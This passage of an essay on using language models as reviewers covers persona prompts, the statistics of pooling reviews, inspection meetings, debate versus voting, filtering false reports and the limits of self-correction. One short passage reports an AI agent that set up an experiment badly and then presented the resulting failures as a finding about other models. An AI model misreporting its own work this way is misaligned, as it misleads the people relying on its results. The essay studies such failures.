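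If a specialist title doesn't improve a model's work within its speciality, it can only make the model miss defects outside it. A narrow assignment may also lead to worthless comments. For example, an agent assigned to review the security of a function that averages response times will find very little to report, but may report something anyway.

The difference between a persona and a perspective is easy to see in two possible prompts for Farrag's chat-command design. One is "You are a senior test engineer. Review this design." The other gives the model the tester's work:

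1. For each behaviour in the design, write a test with an input and an expected result.
2. Quote the passage that gives the expected result.
3. Report every test that you couldn't write, and every test for which two passages give different results.

A reviewer following these steps would have to decide whether the system emits ten events or twelve, and so would notice the contradiction. To test the event logging, it would need to know where the log goes during a test, which could well expose the missing decision about disk writes. But it would not notice a problem when writing the test for pending commands. It would quote the passage about five minutes and move on, because the developer's request for 60 seconds appears only in the conversation.

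## Do different perspectives add more than repeated reviews?

A second review usually finds something that the first missed, even when both reviewers have the same instructions. A different perspective is therefore worthwhile only if it finds more than repeating the same review would. In the experiments that allow this comparison, changing the perspective has added little or nothing. Changing the model has added more, though much of that gain seems to come from the second model being a better reviewer.

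### How much a second review can find

Suppose reviewer A misses defect x with probability a(x), and reviewer B misses it with probability b(x). If they work separately, both miss it with probability a(x) × b(x). For a defect picked at random, this gives

P(both miss) = E[a]E[b] + Cov(a, b)

E[a] is A's average probability of missing a defect, and E[b] is B's. The covariance, Cov(a, b), is positive if the same defects tend to be hard for both, and negative if B tends to catch what A misses. Pooled recall is 1 minus the probability that both miss a defect.

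If B is a second run of A, the covariance becomes the variance of a, which can't be negative. Two runs of one reviewer therefore match the simple product E[a]E[b] only if every defect is equally hard to find, and otherwise they do worse. Repeating a review can catch defects that the reviewer missed by chance, but not those it never notices.

The table shows four pairs of reviewers and work whose defects fall into two equal halves.

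| Pair of reviewers | Chance of catching a defect in the first half | Chance of catching a defect in the second half | Recall of one review | Pooled recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.3 and 0.3 | 60% | 75% |
| Opposite strengths | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.9 | 60% | 93% |
| Weaker specialists | 0.7 and 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.7 | 45% | 76% |
| Generalists | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 60% | 84% |

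The identical reviewers both miss 1% of the easy defects and 49% of the hard ones, or 25% overall. In the formula, this is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.09 = 0.25, where 0.09 is the variance. Reviewers with opposite strengths both miss any given defect with probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. Their covariance is −0.09, so the formula also gives 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07. One reviewer would need six runs to do as well as that pair does with one run each.

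The weaker specialists also have opposite strengths, but a pair of them finds fewer defects than two generalists do. Each specialist misses 30% of the defects in its own half, a quarter fewer than a generalist's 40%, but it misses 80% in the other half, twice as many as a generalist. The chance that both specialists miss a defect is therefore 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 times as high as for two generalists, or 24% instead of 16%. As in Laitenberger and colleagues' calculation, specialists do better than generalists only if they reduce the defects missed in their own half by a larger factor than they increase those missed in the other half.

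This reasoning comes from research on critical software, where engineers sometimes have several teams write the same program in the hope that the versions won't all fail at once. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that versions written independently still fail together more often than independence would predict, because some inputs are hard for everyone. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods, and found that different methods make simultaneous failure less likely. In *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) applied the same idea to finding faults. They showed that repeated applications of one technique aren't independent, and that the value of combining techniques depends on how good each one is and how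 dependent they are on each other.

For people, a(x) is the chance that a reviewer picked at random from those available misses the defect. People with identical instructions still know different things, so there are few defects that every reviewer would miss. Repeated runs of a model, however, differ only by chance. Farrag's single reviewer gave different results from run to run on only 19 of the 141 omitted decisions, so pooling its runs could help with only those. Models may therefore have more to gain from real variety than people do, if prompts can create it.

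### Do readers with different perspectives find different defects?

Regnell and colleagues tested this with 30 master's students at Lund University in 1998. Each student read one of the two generic documents from the NASA experiment, the bank teller machine or the parking garage, as a user, tester or designer. Five students took each role on each document. The three perspectives didn't differ significantly in how many defects they found, how quickly they found them, or which ones they found. When many readers found a defect from one perspective, many also tended to find it from another, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.60. The covariance was therefore positive, but the case for perspectives depends on it being low or negative.

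The paper lists which defects each student found, so we can combine the findings of each pair of students who read the same document. The table compares pairs who shared a perspective with pairs who didn't.

| Document | Pooled recall, same perspective | Pooled recall, different perspectives |
|---|---|---|
| Parking garage | 37.7% | 37.9% |
| Bank teller | 41.7% | 42.0% |

A second reader added a lot, since one student alone found about a quarter of the defects, but giving that reader a different perspective added almost nothing.

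The bank teller figures leave out one student because the paper's data on that student conflict. One table reports that the student found 13 defects, more than anyone else, but the list of individual defects shows none for that student. The published test for differences between perspectives on that document also omits those 13 defects.

Regnell and colleagues concluded from a simulation that their experiment was large enough to reliably detect a difference if readers were over 30 percentage points more likely to find defects that their perspective targeted. But they simulated ten readers per perspective on one document, and the real experiment had five. The test could easily have missed a moderate difference, although the pooled scores show no sign of one.

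They also describe a replication at Kaiserslautern in which 51 students read the same two documents. Perspective readers found significantly more defects than open-ended readers, both alone and in simulated teams. But readers using different perspectives didn't differ significantly in how well they found any of five classes of defect. This fits the NASA results, where much of the benefit seemed to come from having a procedure at all.

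In contrast, *PBR vs. checklist* (2006) reports that perspective-based teams were significantly more effective than checklist teams and that their findings overlapped less, as supporters of perspectives would hope. The experiment used N-fold inspection, in which several teams inspect the same document independently and a moderator merges their lists. However, the two kinds of team differed in their whole reading technique as well as in how varied their assignments were, so variety may not explain the result. A fairer test of variety would compare mixed teams with teams made up entirely of testers, or entirely of designers.

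### Four reviewers against two

Extra reviewers don't always help. In the Lucent project, described in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997), four reviewers found no more defects than two did. The developers were writing a compiler for a telephone switching system. For each piece of code, the researchers drew reviewers at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers, who had no checklists or assigned roles.

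Splitting the reviewers into separate teams didn't help either. Two teams of two found no more defects than one team of four, and two people inspecting separately found no more than one team of two. Porter and colleagues conclude that if methods with several specialised sessions do work better, it is because of their reading techniques, not how they divide people up.

In a typical inspection, no two of their reviewers listed the same defect before the meeting. With so little overlap, four reviewers should have found nearly twice as many defects as two, but they didn't. This may be partly because larger teams rejected more of their members' reports at the meeting, possibly including some real defects.

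The lack of overlap is also weaker evidence than it seems. An average piece of code had about 300 lines, and inspections found around 12 defects per thousand lines, so an average inspection found only three or four. When two reviewers find one or two defects each, chance alone will often leave their lists with nothing in common. The experiment also had only 13 single-team inspections with four reviewers, compared with 26 with two, and the number of defects varied widely between pieces of code. It is decent evidence that doubling the team doesn't double the number of defects found, but it can't rule out a moderate gain.

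### Running the same model again

The security study by Galea Curmi and Wilde shows how much repeating a model's review can add. They ran 24 models twice each on the same program, using the engineered prompt every time. These included the four models they used to compare prompts. Together, the 48 runs found 265 confirmed root causes, with multiple reports of the same underlying fault counted once.

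A common measure of overlap between two reviews is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of defects that both found by the number that at least one found. For the two runs of a single model, it ranged from 0.35 to 0.83, with a median of 0.50. If two reviews each find n defects and have a Jaccard index of J, together they find

2n / (1 + J)

When J is 0.50, the second run increases the number of distinct findings by a third. The increase is almost half when J is 0.35, but only about 9% when J is 0.83.

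GLM-5.3 found the most root causes of any model, with 127 in one run and 115 in the other. The runs had 82 in common, so together they found 160, or 60% of the total. Repetition helped much more here than it helped Farrag's reviewer find omitted decisions. A model searching about 150 files has to choose what to investigate, so its findings depend more on chance than when it reads one design document.

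The other 105 root causes came from other models, and 38 of the 265 were found by only one. Galea Curmi and Wilde take this as evidence that the models complement each other, which is probably true to some extent. But some unique findings would appear even if all the models had the same strengths. Suppose each of the 24 models has a 3% chance of finding some obscure fault in its two runs. The chance that exactly one of them finds it is

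24 × 0.03 × 0.97²³ ≈ 36%

A model that finds a fault by chance when the others miss it would seem to have a special talent. A better test is whether the same model finds that fault again while the others keep missing it. The 24 models also had 48 runs between them, so comparing their total with the 160 from two runs of GLM-5.3 mixes the effects of variety and of many more attempts.

### Adding a second model

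*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared equal numbers of reviews. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Five errors were then planted in each. Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reviewed them in fresh sessions, with the same instructions and only the finished text.

| Two reviews | Errors found | Pooled recall |
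|---|---|---|
| Claude twice | 64 of 150 | 42.7% |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 76 of 145 | 52.4% |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, same 145 errors | 82 of 145 | 56.6% |

(The last two rows omit a text for which one GPT-5.4 review failed.)

The mixed pair did 14 points better than two Claude reviews (95% interval 6.7 to 22.0), but only 4.1 points better than two GPT-5.4 reviews (95% interval −2.1 to 10.3). GPT-5.4 was the stronger reviewer on its own, with an average recall of 40% against Claude's 27%, so most of the 14 points could come from replacing a weaker review with a stronger one.

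The formula shows why a mixed pair is evidence for variety only if it beats both kinds of repeated pair. Since (a − b)² can't be negative, ab is never larger than the average of a² and b². A mixed pair's expected recall is therefore at least the average of the two repeated pairs' expected recalls. Here that average is about 47.5%, so some advantage over two Claude reviews was almost guaranteed. Song's results don't settle the practical question of whether a mixed pair beats two reviews by the better model.

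They also show that the models tend to miss the same errors. In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 57% of the errors, but would have found 64% if their misses had been independent. The covariance of their misses was therefore about +0.07. Adding a third model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised pooled recall by only 1.3 points, to 58.0%.

The choice of runs also matters. Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison uses the best of them. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, while Claude pairs found between 30.0% and 42.7%. Mixed pairs still found more than Claude pairs, but the lower end of their range is below the 52.4% found by the pair of GPT-5.4 reviews.

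An automatic matcher scored the reviews partly by comparing keywords with Korean descriptions of the errors. In the run used for the main comparison, Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English, so the matcher may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. Nobody checked the matcher's results by hand.

Some of the mixed pair's advantage may come from combining results on different kinds of text. On code, Claude's average F1 was 41%, against 30% for GPT-5.4 with the same prompt. On tutorials, Claude's was 24% and GPT-5.4's was 41%. The models have opposite strengths here, as in the example with 93% pooled recall, but a partner's strength on tutorials doesn't help someone who only reviews code. The contrast is also uncertain because there were only ten texts of each kind.

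Song made the same comparison using published results from older models, which had judged whether 900 answers contained errors. The mixed pair's recall was only half a point higher than that of two reviews by one model, a difference that chance could easily explain.

### One team's record of reviews

*A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer* (Stone, 2026) makes a stronger case for mixing models, using two months of reviews from one software team. Two to four models reviewed each of 18 pieces of work, and a person then compared their reports and confirmed 154 defects. Of these, 87 were each found by just one model. Stone calculates that one provider's models found 33.6% of the defects on average, and that two providers' models together found 57.1%.

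The increase from 33.6% to 57.1% overstates what a second opinion adds. Stone counts a provider as missing every defect in work it never reviewed. Kimi K2.6, for example, found 47 of the 100 defects in the work it read, but its score is calculated as 47 of 154. Part of the gain from a second provider therefore comes from reading work the first one never saw, rather than from a difference in what the models can notice.

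The overlap between models that read the same work is more informative. GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.7 Max together found 67 defects, 30 of which both models found, giving a Jaccard index of 0.45. The index for GPT-5.5 and Kimi was 0.36. These figures are slightly lower than the typical overlap between two runs of one model in Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, but the two studies used different code and confirmed defects differently. Stone's team never ran the same model twice on identical work, so we can't tell from its records how much of the gain repetition alone would have provided.

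Low overlap can also result from low recall. If two reviewers each independently find 80% of equally difficult defects, their Jaccard index is 0.67. If each finds 50%, it is 0.33. In Song's comparison, which holds the texts constant, overlap averaged 52% between two Claude reviews, 59% between two GPT-5.4 reviews and 46% between the two models. Reviews from different models therefore seem to differ somewhat more than repeated reviews from the same model.

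### Do better models make the same mistakes?

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so their errors may be correlated. Song cites *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025), which analysed more than 350 models. On one set of benchmarks, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each had picked at random from three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more correlated errors.

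This gives some reason to expect a second model to add less as models improve. However, the evidence comes largely from multiple-choice questions, and two models that give the same wrong answers can still miss different defects in a program. A gap in knowledge that both models share is probably more worrying than a defect they both miss by chance, because neither repeating the review nor changing the model will fill the gap.

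### Changing the persona or the model

Few experiments change both the persona and the model. In one of Song's case studies, three models audited two C libraries from the viewpoints of an attacker, a defender and an architect. The overlap in findings (Jaccard index) averaged 0.23 between different viewpoints of the same model and 0.15 between different models with the same viewpoint, so changing the model changed the findings more than changing the viewpoint did. But nobody checked whether the findings were real, and false reports that differ from run to run also lower the overlap. Without a repeated run of the same model and viewpoint, we also can't tell whether the viewpoints changed anything.

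The blogger clementzach tried both changes in August 2026 on short Python programs written by GPT-5.6 Luna or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. A model from the other company had about 47% higher odds of noticing a faulty program than the model that wrote it. A "creative" persona had about 19% higher odds than the "cautious" one used to write the code. The post reports overall recall of 12%, but its statistical model implies about 30%, so these results deserve little weight.

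In the better evidence on personas, Farrag and Rajan both got more from running one reviewer three times than from a team of personas. But those personas mostly had no procedure to follow, so a model that has to write tests might still be a better second reviewer than another run of an open-ended prompt.

### Equal cost is different from equal numbers

Running a cheaper model twice found slightly more root causes than running the most productive model once, for less than a quarter of the price. Based on the costs that Galea Curmi and Wilde report, one run of GLM-5.3, the most productive model, cost about $105 and found 121 root causes on average. Two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna cost about $23 in total and together found 130. Two runs of GLM-5.3-Flash would have cost about $9 at list prices and found 129.

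A second GLM-5.3 run cost another $105 and added 39 root causes on average. The same money would have bought about nine runs of GPT-5.6 Luna or more than twenty of GLM-5.3-Flash. The later cheap runs would find fewer and fewer new faults, and all of them together might still miss some that a second GLM-5.3 run would catch. Galea Curmi and Wilde don't report how many faults each pair of models found together, so we can't tell from their results which purchase is better. The prices also exclude merging and confirming the reports, work that grows with every review and could easily cost more than the cheap runs.

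## Should reviewers confer, and how should false reports be removed?

Pooling several reviews gives a longer list of reports, and somebody has to work out which ones are real. In traditional inspections, reviewers do part of this work in a meeting, where they may also find defects that nobody found alone or discard real ones. Experiments on people suggest that meetings add few defects and lose at least as many, but are good at removing false reports.

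### What a meeting adds and loses

A meeting gain is a defect that a team first finds at the meeting. A meeting loss is a defect that a member found beforehand but the team left off its list. Lawrence Votta reported in 1993 that gains made up only about 5% of the defects found in design inspections at AT&T. In the requirements experiment by Porter and Votta, gains were similarly small, and losses cancelled them out.

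A later AT&T study of more than 100 code inspections seemed to contradict this, with an average gain of 33%. Many of the meetings produced nothing new, while in some inspections as much as 80% of the defects first came up at the meeting. In 1995, McCarthy, Porter and colleagues looked for an explanation in *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives*. They noticed that high gains were associated with particular developers. Some developers searched for defects alone and used the meeting to report them. Others read alone only to get to know the code and started searching at the meeting, as Fagan had intended, so they found more there.

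The researchers also went back to their notes on the code inspections, which were detailed enough in 40% of cases. In those cases, only 30% of the gains came during or just after a visible discussion. The rest may have come from looking at the code a second time.

To test this, they had 21 graduate students inspect the water-level and cruise-control documents from Porter and Votta's experiment, in teams of three. Each inspection had two sessions of up to two and a half hours. Team members prepared alone and then searched together, searched alone and then met, or searched alone twice without meeting. The table gives average team recall, with the number of inspections in brackets.

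| Two sessions | Water level | Cruise control |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare alone, then search together | 38% (1) | 15% (4) |
| Search alone, then meet | 29% (1) | 23% (2) |
| Search alone twice | 47% (4) | 42% (1) |

Overall, teams whose members searched alone twice and never met found 46% of the defects, about double what the other teams found. That exaggerates the benefit, because four of their five inspections were of the easier document, the water-level one. They also did better on each document separately, but half the cells in the table contain a single team, and one of the four teams that inspected the water-level document without meeting found only 29%.

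In the cruise-control inspection without a meeting, the second session found at least three new defects. The three members found 4, 1 and 3 defects in the first session and 1, 4 and 3 in the second. Their combined list had 11 different defects, and the first session found at most 8 of them.

Larger experiments had similar results. *Investigating the influence of software inspection process parameters on inspection meeting performance* compared the defects that 31 teams had found before and after meeting. The pooled individual lists contained significantly more defects of every class than the meeting lists. Teams that put more effort into the meeting had larger gains, but they could have spent that time reading.

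The case for meetings is that they reduce false reports. In *Assessing defect detection performance of interacting teams in object-oriented design inspection* (2004), 54 undergraduates inspected design documents. Teams that met found few new defects and were less effective than nominal teams, but they made fewer false reports. *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?* (1998) studied 24 groups of three and found that meetings took more effort and uncovered no more defects, but reduced false reports. In *Assessing Software Review Meetings*, Porter and Johnson jointly reanalysed the data from their separate experiments on meetings and found "many striking similarities" between the results.

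So the useful part of a meeting seems to be that other people check each report, and that may not require a meeting. One colleague could go through the pooled list and record a reason for each rejection, which would also make it harder to lose a real defect unnoticed.

### Debate or a vote?

Multi-agent debate is the closest thing to a meeting of models. Several copies of a model answer a question separately, read one another's answers and answer again, often for several rounds. The final answer is usually the one that most copies give. Voting on the first answers takes less computation, so debate is worthwhile only if it gives better answers than that vote.

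Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, made this comparison with five copies of a model on seven question sets covering subjects such as arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense. The table shows average accuracy, using the best number of rounds for each kind of debate.

| Model | One agent | Vote without debate | Best debate between equals | Best debate with a central agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
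| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.0% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% | 60.9% |

Voting beat debate with both models, but Qwen's gap comes entirely from arithmetic, where voting got 99% right and debate 76%. On the other six sets, debate averaged 73.4% and voting 73.2%. With Llama, voting stays about two points ahead when arithmetic is excluded.

Choi and colleagues explain the result by modelling an agent's belief as an urn of balls. Suppose 6 of an agent's 10 balls stand for the right answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball, so it is right 60% of the time. It then adds a matching ball for each answer it sees. If it sees five answers from agents like itself, on average three are right, which gives it 9 right balls out of 15, still 60%. Its belief is what mathematicians call a martingale, which may rise or fall in any one debate but doesn't change on average.

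These agents count answers without judging the arguments for them. If correct arguments are more convincing than wrong ones, debate could beat a vote. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a competing theory by Hu and colleagues that gives conditions under which it does. Choi and colleagues also improved debate by giving correct answers more influence. Debate might still help in reviewing, because a report that includes an input on which the program fails should be more convincing than a bare claim.

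*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) used a better control. Three copies of a small model either debated a question or reconsidered it alone for the same number of rounds. The study covered 2,400 questions and three models, and measured how agents influenced each other as well as their accuracy on questions with a reference answer. For two of the models, debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a vote using the same amount of compute. The third model's gain could easily be due to chance. But all three agents agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often after debating than after reconsidering alone.

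The agents often switched answers before doing any reasoning. Batra and colleagues interrupted them right after they had read the other answers and made them choose. In 65.4% of the cases where Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer in a debate, it had already chosen the new answer when interrupted, compared with 22.3% of the cases where it changed its answer after reconsidering alone.

Agreement after a debate is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviewers. Suppose a reviewer has a 50% chance of reporting a defect if it is real, and a 10% chance of reporting it if it isn't. One report multiplies the odds that the defect is real by 5, and two independent reports multiply them by 25. If the second reviewer copied the first, the multiplier is still 5. Batra and colleagues estimate that after repeated rounds, three debating agents provide roughly as much evidence as one independent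 opinion.

Some results favour debate. In *HCP-MAD* (2026), a vote that took account of an earlier debate scored 54.04% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, against 52.53% for a simple vote, but this corresponds to only 107 against 104 right answers out of 198. On programming tasks, *Enhancing LLM Performance Through Debate* (2025) found that debate helped models summarise code and made little difference when they translated it between programming languages. It made them significantly worse at predicting a program's input or output, the task most like following code by hand in a review.

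None of these experiments asked models to find defects, and majority voting works poorly for lists of defects. If each of three independent reviewers has a 30% chance of finding a defect, there is a 66% chance that at least one reports it, but only a 22% chance that two or more do. In Stone's records, requiring two models to agree would have thrown out more than half of the confirmed defects. The voting experiments support keeping reviewers apart while they search, but deciding which reports are real requires a better method than counting how many reviewers made each one.

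### Merging the reports

Many review systems have one agent combine everyone's reports. Choi and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, in which a central agent read all the answers and wrote the updated answer in each round. On average, it did worse than the other arrangements and worse than a single agent. Qwen got between 43% and 55% of arithmetic questions right with a central agent, and 81% as a single agent. A central agent's mistake affects the whole group, whereas a vote can outweigh one agent's mistake.

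Merging defect reports should be easier, because the merging agent doesn't have to choose a single answer. Merging can still lose findings, as it did in Farrag's study of personas.

Galea Curmi and Wilde took more care, because models often describe the same fault in different words or put several faults into one report:

1. They split each report into single claims and kept a link from each claim to the original report.
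2. They looked up known faults with a similar file, line, title or description.
3. In a separate pass, they matched the claim to one of those faults or recorded it as a new one.
4. They reviewed ambiguous matches, then checked the whole list for faults that they had wrongly merged or split.

They describe this matching as the hardest part of scaling up their study. The links let anyone trace what happened to a report, which a written summary usually doesn't allow. The procedure also separates judging whether two reports describe the same fault from judging whether the fault is real. An agent told to "summarise the important findings" has to make both judgements at once, and any finding it leaves out may be lost without a record.

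### When models reject their own findings

In the same study, each model rechecked its own findings by reading the code, without running it. Galea Curmi and Wilde then audited the rejected findings from 12 models, with two runs each. Of the 1,232 findings that the models explicitly rejected, later review judged 680 (55%) true, 541 false and 11 uncertain.

This makes the check look worse than it was. A model often reported the same fault more than once in a run, and rejecting one report doesn't lose the fault if the model keeps another. Counting each fault once for each run that found it, the models lost 455 real faults and kept 3,979, a loss of about 10%.

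That may still be a poor trade. The rejected pile contained 455 faults that the models had kept nowhere else in the same run, or 37% of the 1,232 reports. Someone reading the pile would find a lost fault in more than one report out of three. (The reviewers counted some faults as true that the program's maintainers might regard as an acceptable risk, so the useful share could be lower.)

The models also differed a lot in how many of their real faults they kept. GPT-5.6 Sol kept 98.2%, while the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro kept only 77.4%. Yet their false-report rates among the security findings they kept were almost the same, at 5.9% and 5.5%. DeepSeek's rate was the lowest of all 24 models in the study, so a filter can have a low false-report rate and still discard nearly a quarter of the real faults.

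The wording of the check may have caused some of the losses. The instructions were to accept a finding only if it was "Real AND exploitable", but the models had also reported ordinary bugs that no attacker could exploit. A model that followed the instructions literally would reject a real bug because it wasn't a security hole. A filter should first check whether the program does something wrong, and a later step should judge how much the error matters.

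### Asking for an explanation and a fix

A filter can also accept too many reports, and asking for more explanation may make this worse. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. The models judged from the description alone whether a program met its requirements. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no.

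The table shows how often each model rejected correct programs from HumanEval and MBPP, two widely used sets of small Python tasks.

| Model | HumanEval, verdict only | HumanEval, explanation | HumanEval, explanation and fix | MBPP, verdict only | MBPP, explanation | MBPP, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
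| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

Every model rejected more correct programs with the longest prompt than with the shortest, on these two sets and on a third, smaller one. Asking only for an explanation had mixed effects. The longest prompt also usually made models accept fewer buggy programs, but this reduction was often much smaller than the increase in correct programs rejected. On HumanEval's 164 tasks, GPT-4o accepted 4 fewer buggy programs but rejected 77 more correct ones.

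The longest prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation, so GPT-4o's explanations didn't cause it to reject these programs. Perhaps instructions about what to do after a "no" suggest that "no" is the expected answer.

Some of the rejections may be reasonable, because the task descriptions can be vague and a program that passes the benchmark's tests might not satisfy every sensible reading of its description. That could help explain the high rates on MBPP, but not why the same model rejects more of the same programs when the prompt gets longer. The models are old, so their rates are probably a poor guide to those of current models, but the effect of the prompt is still worth testing on any new reviewer.

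Jin and Chen sorted the reasons that models gave for 4,190 wrong rejections. Almost half were broad claims that the logic was wrong, often without an example that anyone could check. In 14% of cases the model invented a requirement, in 13% it claimed a mistake at a boundary that the program handled correctly, and in 12% it misread the description.

They suggest requiring a reviewer to quote the requirement that the program violates and give an input that produces the wrong result. For the function that averages response times, a reviewer can quote "Mean of the response times" and give a test case for which the function returns 66.7 instead of 150. A reviewer who complains that the function accepts negative times has no requirement to quote. Evidence that can be run is even better. When Jin and Chen tested each original program against the model's proposed fix, the average share of correct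 HumanEval programs that were rejected fell from 54.8% to 16.3%.

OpenAI found the same trade-off in 2024 with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code. It was good at catching bugs that people had inserted, but settings that made it catch more bugs also made it invent more problems.

### Which findings should a person see?

The evidence favours pooling widely and then filtering. Reviewers search separately, all their findings go into one pool, and a later check looks for evidence for or against each one. A person should then read a finding if

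p × M > R

where p is the probability that the finding is real, M is the cost of missing it, and R is the cost of the time it takes to read and check it. The threshold for p is therefore R / M. (If false reports also lead people to change correct code, the threshold should be higher.)

We can use the rule to judge the self-check in Galea Curmi and Wilde's study. About 37% of the rejected reports described a fault that wasn't in any report the model kept, so the rejected reports are worth reading if the harm from missing a fault is more than 1 / 0.37, or 2.7, times the burden of reading a report. That is surely true for security holes in a program that companies rely on.

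Suppose a team pools three independent reviews of a change and gets 30 different reports, each taking 10 minutes to check. The team has records of how often past reports were correct, broken down by the kind of evidence that came with them.

| Evidence | Reports | Chance of being real | Expected real defects | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An input that makes the program fail | 6 | 95% | 5.7 | 60 minutes |
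| Another reviewer traced the fault through the code | 10 | 60% | 6.0 | 100 minutes |
| Neither | 14 | 10% | 1.4 | 140 minutes |

If the change belongs to a prototype, a missed defect might add an hour of work later. The threshold is then 10 / 60, or 17%, so the team should read the 16 reports with evidence and ignore the other 14. Checking those 14 would take 140 minutes and save only about 84.

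If the change belongs to a payment system, a missed defect might take 20 hours to deal with. The threshold then falls to 10 / 1,200, or less than 1%, and the 14 reports without evidence are well worth checking, since two hours and twenty minutes of reading would save about 28 hours on average.

The team should take the probabilities from its own records, because a model's stated confidence may have little to do with how often it is right. The rule also assumes that people recognise a real defect when they read about it, but someone who has just dismissed a dozen false reports may well dismiss the next one even if it is real. The payment team should therefore try to get better evidence for those 14 reports before handing them to a person.

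## Can a model find the defects in its own work?

The easiest reviewer to arrange is the model that has just produced the work, because it is already running and has the whole conversation about what the user wanted. Software inspection limits how people can review their own work. Fagan let authors attend, but a moderator led the inspection and checked the author's fixes. Under IEEE 1028, an engineering standard for software reviews, authors may not lead an inspection of their own work and should not read it aloud or keep the record.

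Glenford Myers gave two reasons in *The Art of Software Testing* (1979) why programmers shouldn't test their own programs. People don't like looking for faults in something they have just built, and a programmer who misunderstood the specification will probably misunderstand it again when testing. The first reason may not apply to a model, but the second does. A model that wrongly treats Python lists as starting at index 1 will write a loop that starts at 1 and then approve it when reviewing its code.

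Current models can miss defects in their own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about the models, although its own set-up had caused them.

### Finding an error, locating it and repairing it

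Self-correction requires a model to notice that something is wrong, work out where, and repair it. For the function that averages response times, the model has to notice that 66.7 can't be right, trace the error to the skipped item and the divisor, and change both lines.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries, including their own. The criticisms helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, and larger models were better at using their own criticisms to improve a summary. But the models also seemed to detect flaws that they didn't include in their criticisms.

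In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues asked models to review their answers to reasoning problems and try again, without telling them whether the answers were right. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review. Some earlier studies had found gains, but they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

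Simple arithmetic explains why a good model can get worse. If it starts with accuracy a, repairs a share s of its wrong answers and spoils a share f of its right ones, its new accuracy is

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)s

A model that starts at 95% accuracy and corrects half of its wrong answers gains 2.5 points, but it loses that gain if it also changes 2.6% of its right answers to wrong ones. The same applies to a coding agent that reviews its own program and acts on every defect report, because a better program has more correct code to break.

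Models seem to have more trouble finding their mistakes than fixing them. Tyen and colleagues (2024) gave models step-by-step solutions to reasoning problems and asked them to find the first mistake. Even strong models did badly. But when the researchers told a model where the mistake was and had it continue from there, it often reached the right answer. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a critical survey of this research, Kamoi and colleagues also concluded that the difficulty lies in finding errors. They found no study in which a model had corrected itself using only feedback from a prompted model, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction. Reliable outside feedback and large-scale training for self-correction both helped.

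These results don't show that models are generally unable to find errors. To find a mistake in a reasoning problem, a model may have to solve the problem again, and if it could do that reliably, it would probably have been right the first time. Many defects in programs and designs are easier to check. For example, a reviewer can notice that a design specifies ten events but lists twelve, even if the reviewer doesn't know which number is right.

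### The self-correction blind spot

*Self-Correction Bench*, a set of tests by Ken Tsui, tests whether models fail to correct errors because they lack the knowledge or because they don't use it. If a user writes that 17 + 8 is 24 and asks for half of the total, a model will probably point out the mistake. But if the researcher puts "17 + 8 is 24, so" at the start of the model's own answer, the model may continue with "half of it is 12". The self-correction blind spot is the difference between how often models correct an error in a user's message and how often they correct the same error in their own answer.

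Across 14 open-weight models without special training in reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5%, meaning that for every 100 errors a model corrected when they came from someone else, it corrected only about 35 in its own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports lower but still large blind spots for two of Anthropic's models, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

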